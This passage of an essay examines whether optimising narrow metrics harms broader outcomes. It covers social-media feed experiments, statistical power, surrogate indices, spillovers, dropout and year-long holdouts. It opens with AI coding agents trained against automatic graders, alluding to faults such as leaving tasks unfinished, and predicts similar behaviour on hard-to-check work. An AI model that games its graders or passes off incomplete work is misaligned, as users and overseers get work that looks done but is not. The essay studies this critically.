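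The evidence is mainly one experienced user's impressions, along with conversations with others, and the author did not compare models trained with different graders. The author says that these projects were unusually difficult and that people who closely supervise agents on ordinary programming probably see fewer such problems. Some failures may reflect limited ability. For example, Opus 4.6 left fewer tasks unfinished than Opus 4.5, which the author attributes mostly to its being able to handle five times as much text at once.

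Anthropic has since released newer models. The essay gives about a 70% chance that these particular faults would be greatly reduced within a year, and about a 45% chance that they would almost disappear. But it predicts that similar behaviour will very likely persist on the tasks that are hardest to check, where even experts often disagree about what counts as good work.

METR has begun to test that kind of work. It tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks before the model's release in September 2026 (METR, 2026). One was a version of a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, which can be scored by timing the training. Another used a collection of conceptual arguments with ratings.

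In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published a wider update for METR, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's coverage, reports the results. With longer and more open-ended tasks added, some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but models remained weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding. They were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of them useful.

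Even so, METR rates newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" for designing tests, whereas a year earlier models were "clearly below the bar". If training on checkable tasks was weakening this kind of judgement, other improvements must have more than made up for it. The weaker results may mean that skills learned from automatic checks carry over only partly to work that has no such checks, or that designing a useful test is harder than writing a program that passes one. METR researcher Matt Putz expects trends on tasks like these to remain hard to establish.

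## Why fair comparisons are hard to make

Few comparisons isolate the effect of a system's objective, because the systems usually differ in other ways too. Even when only the objective differs, the effects may be too small to detect or may appear only after the study ends. Some of these problems make narrow metrics look better than they are, and others make them look worse.

### Feeds and models that differ in other ways

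A large platform's full ranking formula often has hundreds of terms and adjustments besides the main engagement predictions, according to Cunningham and colleagues, and even "chronological" test groups usually keep some quality filters. No public experiment on a large platform has compared pure engagement ranking with a broad objective. The Bluesky experiment came closer because Brady and colleagues could build the feeds themselves, but their alternative mainly limited posts from extreme and very prolific users.

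Quality terms in a ranking formula, such as penalties for clickbait, make an "engagement-ranked" feed look better than it would if it were ranked by engagement alone. If those penalties already prevent most of the harm, an experiment that adds another quality term measures only the remaining benefit.

The existing feed also benefits from years of tuning. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) summarises a workshop of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. It reports that platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run between 10,000 and more than 100,000 experiments a year. A new feed with a broader objective may have had only a few months of work. If it does worse in a comparison, its objective may be worse, or its designers may not have had time to find good weights.

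Chatbots and agents built for different purposes usually also differ in size, training data and release date. GPT-5 was less agreeable than GPT-4o, for example, but OpenAI had changed much else about the model. Researchers can avoid this problem by training two copies of a small model with different rewards, as Liang and colleagues did with their shopping adviser. Ideally, they should repeat each training run several times, because two runs with the same reward can give different results. Developers have little reason to do this with their largest models, since they would have to pay to train versions they don't intend to release.

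### Effects too small for most experiments

Because changes in ranking typically move broad outcomes by less than 0.05 SD, experiments have to be large. A difference between two groups has to be about 1.96 standard errors from zero to pass the usual 5% significance test. For an 80% chance of passing, the true effect has to be about 0.84 standard errors larger than that, or 2.8 in total. With n people in each group, the standard error is √(2/n) SD, which gives this formula:

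n = 2 × 2.8² / effect²

The number of people needed rises quickly as the effect gets smaller:

| True effect | People per group, final survey only | People per group, with a survey before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 SD | 1,600 | 560 |
| 0.05 SD | 6,300 | 2,300 |
| 0.03 SD | 17,400 | 6,300 |
| 0.02 SD | 39,200 | 14,100 |

The last column applies if people's answers before and after the experiment have a correlation of 0.8. The earlier answers then explain 0.8², or 64%, of the variation between people, so the study needs only 36% as many participants. Using earlier answers works better for stable attitudes, such as feelings about a political party, than for moods that change from day to day.

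A study with 1,000 people per group and only a final survey has an 80% chance of detecting an effect on well-being of about 0.13 SD. A non-significant result is therefore very weak evidence against an effect of 0.03 SD.

Combining several treatment groups also makes small effects easier to detect. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* had about 1,400 people in each of its five treatment groups and 2,729 in its control group. If everyone had answered both surveys, with a correlation of 0.8 between them, the experiment would have had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.055 SD for one ranking, or 0.038 SD for all five combined. The researchers committed to combining the groups before they saw the results, so the results could not have influenced that choice. But the combined figure is an average, so it doesn't show which of the five rankings worked.

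The researchers reported an effect on polarisation of 0.027 SD. On the same assumptions, even with the groups combined, an experiment of this size would detect a true effect that small only about half the time. Significant results from such experiments tend to exaggerate the effect, because an estimate is more likely to reach significance when chance has pushed it upwards.

### Studies that end too soon

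Launch tests usually last one or two weeks, though Sigerson and colleagues give a range of three days to three months across platforms. Participants said that a ranking change on social media takes about a month to reach half its eventual effect on daily active users. The music service Pandora tested different amounts of advertising and found that effects after a year could be more than double those after two months.

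However, short tests usually get the direction of an effect right. Most participants did not regard reversals as a common problem. Microsoft once looked for experiments in which a statistically significant effect later became significant in the opposite direction, and found none.

Most launch tests concern small product changes, so this doesn't show that reversals would be rare after a change of objective. Participants thought reversals were more likely when platforms changed how they used signals of content quality, which is the kind of change most relevant to the own-metric claim. They also mentioned games that charge players aggressively, which raises revenue at first but later reduces it by driving players away.

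### Predicting late effects from early ones

*The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to estimate an experiment's long-term effects without waiting for them. Researchers first study a separate set of people, whose early behaviour and long-term outcomes are both known, to learn how early behaviour predicts the outcome. They then use the early behaviour of each person in the experiment to predict that person's outcome. This prediction is the surrogate index, and the difference in its average between the treatment and control groups is the estimated long-term effect.

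In an invented example, a platform wants to predict how a new ranking will change the number of days a month people use it a year from now. Among past users, each extra click a week went with 0.1 more active days a month, and each extra saved post with 0.5 more. If the new ranking adds three clicks a week and no saves, an index using these weights predicts a gain of 0.3 days a month.

The key assumption, called surrogacy, is that the treatment affects the long-term outcome only through the early measures. Suppose the extra clicks come from misleading headlines, and people gradually lose trust in the feed. If the loss of trust reduces active days by 0.5, the true effect is a loss of 0.2 days, but the index still predicts a gain. Researchers can't detect the mistake from the two datasets, because neither contains both the treatment and the long-term outcome.

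Athey and colleagues use a similar example, in which a company predicts purchases from clicks on adverts. Clicks may be a good guide to purchases when adverts are informative, but a clickbait advert attracts clicks from people with no interest in the product. Adding time spent on the seller's website would probably reduce the prediction error. With more early measures, a treatment has fewer ways to affect the outcome unnoticed.

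The method also assumes that early behaviour predicts the outcome in the same way for both sets of people. Hidden differences between people can distort the prediction. For example, planning a wedding can lead someone both to save many Pins and to keep coming back to Pinterest. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) warns that these differences can make estimates of long-term effects too large, and that a change can raise short-term engagement while reducing retention.

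Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job-training programme in California with nine years of results. They set aside the long-term results from one site, Riverside, and used data from three other sites to learn how early employment predicted later employment. Riverside's first six quarters were enough to estimate the programme's effect on average employment over the nine years, with a standard error 35% smaller than that of the direct estimate.

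Feeds are a harder case because a new ranking formula keeps affecting users after the early measurements, whereas a training course ends. *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* points out that earlier surrogate methods often estimate the long-term effects of short-term treatments, such as job training. Sigerson and colleagues say that a permanent change violates the classical surrogacy assumption because it continues to affect the outcome after the experiment.

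Netflix has tested a simple version of the surrogate index that predicts a later effect from earlier readings of the same measure. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) examined 200 experiments with 1,098 test groups. Conclusions from the first 14 days matched those from day 63 about 95% of the time. But the early data identified only 65–79% of the changes that had a significant benefit at day 63.

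These figures are compatible because most changes have no clear effect. If 100 out of 1,000 changes are worth launching, a method that finds 65 of them and wrongly approves 15 others gives the right answer for 950 changes but still misses over a third of the good ones. The comparison stopped at nine weeks, so it can't rule out reversals that take a year.

Predicting a long-term outcome can still work better than maximising an early measure. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) used a surrogate index to estimate an effect on revenue over 18 months. With more than a month of data, its estimates were indistinguishable from the one based on actual revenue. Choosing whom to target by revenue in the first one to six months did not detectably improve on the company's existing practice.

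But a surrogate index is still a proxy, and a company that uses one to choose among thousands of changes will tend to select those that the index overestimates. One workshop participant gave the example of a company that finds a link between engagement on day 7 and engagement on day 60. The company could send everyone a notification every seven days, which would raise day-7 engagement, but the link would no longer hold. Sigerson and colleagues therefore recommend checking any such index against at least a few long experiments.

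### Spillovers between groups

Comparing two groups assumes that one group's treatment doesn't affect the other, but on a social network it often does. For example, if publishers respond to a new ranking formula with angrier posts that both groups see, an experiment can underestimate the formula's harm.

Spillovers can also exaggerate a benefit. Suppose 100 jobs are available to 200 equally qualified people, and half of them get a better tool for finding vacancies. If that half get 60 of the jobs and the others get 40, the tool appears to raise people's chances of getting a job by 50%. But if everyone had the tool, still only 100 people would get jobs.

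Some changes that LinkedIn tests on job seekers also affect employers. In *Scalable Network-Aware Experiment Design for Two-Sided Marketplaces*, Su and Yan (2026) describe how LinkedIn limits these spillovers by giving everyone in a cluster of connected people the same version. Requiring clusters to have few outside links reduces spillovers, but fewer clusters qualify, so the experiment is less likely to detect an effect.

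If people in the same cluster resemble one another, each extra person adds less information. The required sample then grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the size of each cluster and r is the share of variation that lies between clusters. With 1,000 people per cluster and an r of 0.01, the factor is about 11, so detecting an effect of 0.05 SD takes about 69,000 people per group instead of 6,300.

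A recommendation system can also cause spillovers by learning from people's reactions. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) describes a short-video platform that tried to reduce late-night use by promoting videos in which celebrities encouraged people to rest. During the campaign week, late-night use rose by 14.75% among the randomly chosen users who received this treatment, and their total use rose by 2.18%. The increase lasted for weeks after the campaign.

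Luo and colleagues argue that the recommender had been showing some people less celebrity content than they wanted, and that it learned this from their reactions to the reminders. It recommended more related videos after the campaign ended. The experiment therefore measured the combined effect of the reminders and the recommender's response to them. If a recommender uses what it learns from one group to choose videos for the other, both groups' feeds change and the difference between them shrinks.

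### People who leave

People who dislike a system may stop using it, which can make the system look better. Suppose 1,000 people use each of two feeds, and on each feed 900 rate their satisfaction at 7 out of 10. The other 100 give the first feed 5 and stay, but give the second feed 2 and leave. The true averages are 6.8 and 6.5, but a survey of people still using each feed would give 6.8 and 7.0, ranking the worse feed higher.

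Short tests have a related bias towards heavy users. Someone who opens an app once a month may not appear in a one-week experiment, whereas the heaviest users almost certainly will. Sigerson and colleagues note that the two kinds of user may respond differently.

Keeping people in an independent study is difficult too. *Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, 2024), the registration for that experiment, projected about 15,000 recruits, of whom at most 12,000 would stay to the end. The first survey received 16,823 responses and the last received 3,739. Dropout did not differ significantly between the groups, but when the effect is only 0.03 SD, a difference in dropout too small to detect could still distort the result.

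### Choosing what to measure

A system tends to do best on the measure it was optimised for. A feed ranked by engagement will usually beat one ranked by predicted survey answers on time spent, but lose to it on actual survey answers. A fair comparison needs a measure that neither system was optimised for, but researchers have not agreed on how to measure a broad objective.

In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, the ranking that added news reduced polarisation the most but also worsened reported experiences the most. Whether that ranking was better for people depends on how much each outcome matters, which can't be determined from the data.

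Researchers also have to choose how to define each measure. For example, polarisation can be measured as the gap between a person's ratings of the two parties. If someone becomes 3 degrees cooler towards their own party and 1 degree cooler towards the other, the gap shrinks by 2 degrees. This counts as less polarisation, although the person now likes both parties less.

Survey results also depend on wording. Participants in Cunningham and colleagues' workshop had often found significant differences between asking whether a post makes the user angry and asking whether it would make people angry. A platform can try different wordings until it finds a harmless-sounding question it can use to justify a controversial change.

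For agents, the choice of scoring rule can decide the result, as it did when METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Results that stay private

Companies hold most of the evidence and have more reason to publish their successes than their failures. But the public record may exaggerate the failures of narrow metrics. Sigerson and colleagues report that workshop participants thought reversals are over-represented in published work because they are more interesting results.

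Many of the participants worked for the platforms whose practices they described. Their judgement draws on far more experiments than outsiders can see, but it can't be checked independently. Sigerson and colleagues acknowledge that there is little systematic public evidence on how effects change over time.

Even if a company published all its long experiments, they would give an incomplete picture. Teams usually stop ordinary experiments early if the effects are very large, whether good or bad. Long-term holdout groups are expensive to maintain, so platforms tend to reserve them for the most important changes. Teams are especially likely to stop a change that looks bad at first, so they rarely find out whether it would have helped in the long run.

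### What a better study would look like

To separate the effect of measuring outcomes over a longer period from the effect of measuring more kinds of benefit, a platform could train four copies of the same recommendation model with the same data, computing power and amount of tuning. It would optimise one for engagement today, one for retention over a year, and the other two for a wide range of benefits to users, measured today for one and over a year for the other. The two models optimised for outcomes over a year would have to rank posts by predictions of those outcomes, so the study would partly test how good the predictions are.

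The platform would assign each version to whole communities with few outside links, and each version would learn only from its own users. Independent researchers would choose the outcomes in advance and survey everyone, including people who had left the platform. After at least a year, all the groups would get the same feed for a few weeks, as in Google's advertising experiments, to show how their habits had changed. The platform would have to publish the results whatever they were.

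For agents, researchers could train several copies of one model with each reward. Experts could then judge each agent's finished projects without knowing its reward, both immediately and after other people had worked with the projects for months.

Both studies would be expensive, and no company has an obvious reason to pay for them. A platform might also find it hard to justify giving anyone a feed without quality terms for a year. The feed experiment would capture little of any effect on national politics or on the habits of publishers who write for every platform.

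### Year-long holdouts

*Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), from the Knight-Georgetown Institute's expert group, proposes a more practical approach. Platforms would continuously run holdout experiments of at least 12 months, starting a new holdout group each year. People in the group would keep the design in use at the start, while everyone else received the year's changes. Platforms would publish the combined results, and an independent auditor would check them.

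Each platform would report at least the share of each group still using it daily after, for example, one, six and 12 months, surveys of people's experiences, and measures of wider harms or benefits. Counting everyone who started avoids studying only those who stay. The group would also include extra people from populations at particular risk, such as children or the heaviest 1% of users, because an overall average can hide their results.

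A large platform can manage a holdout group of the size needed. Moehring and colleagues suggest that where a year's changes typically move a metric by a few percentage points, the group should be large enough to detect a change of one point. If about half of users are still active daily, that requires roughly 20,000 users in the holdout group, because the remaining users serve as an almost unlimited comparison group.

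A one-year holdout would be long enough to catch a reversal like YouTube's, which took three months, but might miss one like Facebook's, which may have taken up to two years. Starting a new holdout each year could also hide a slow decline. If each year's changes lowered well-being by 0.02 SD, each holdout would show only that loss, although the total after five years would be 0.1 SD. Keeping part of each holdout group for longer would solve this.

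If the platform stopped retraining the holdout's models, that feed would get worse and the year's changes would look better than they were. Moehring and colleagues therefore want the auditor to examine both systems. But retraining the holdout's models on everyone's behaviour could expose the holdout to the effects of the changes it is supposed to avoid. The proposal also lets platforms define their own measures of wider harms and benefits, so the auditor would need to check that they hadn't chosen measures that made their results look misleadingly good.

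The proposal's main weakness as a test of narrow metrics is that it compares this year's feed with last year's. Both may rank mostly by engagement, and the result combines the effects of every change made in between. The holdout would show if new features raised use at first and then drove people away within a year, but not whether a feed with a broader objective would have done better.

Moehring and colleagues also want platforms to offer at least one feed designed for users' long-term value. People who choose such a feed will differ from those who don't, so comparing the two groups would be misleading. But a platform could directly compare its usual objective with a broader one by assigning the feed to a random group of users for a year and publishing the same measures.
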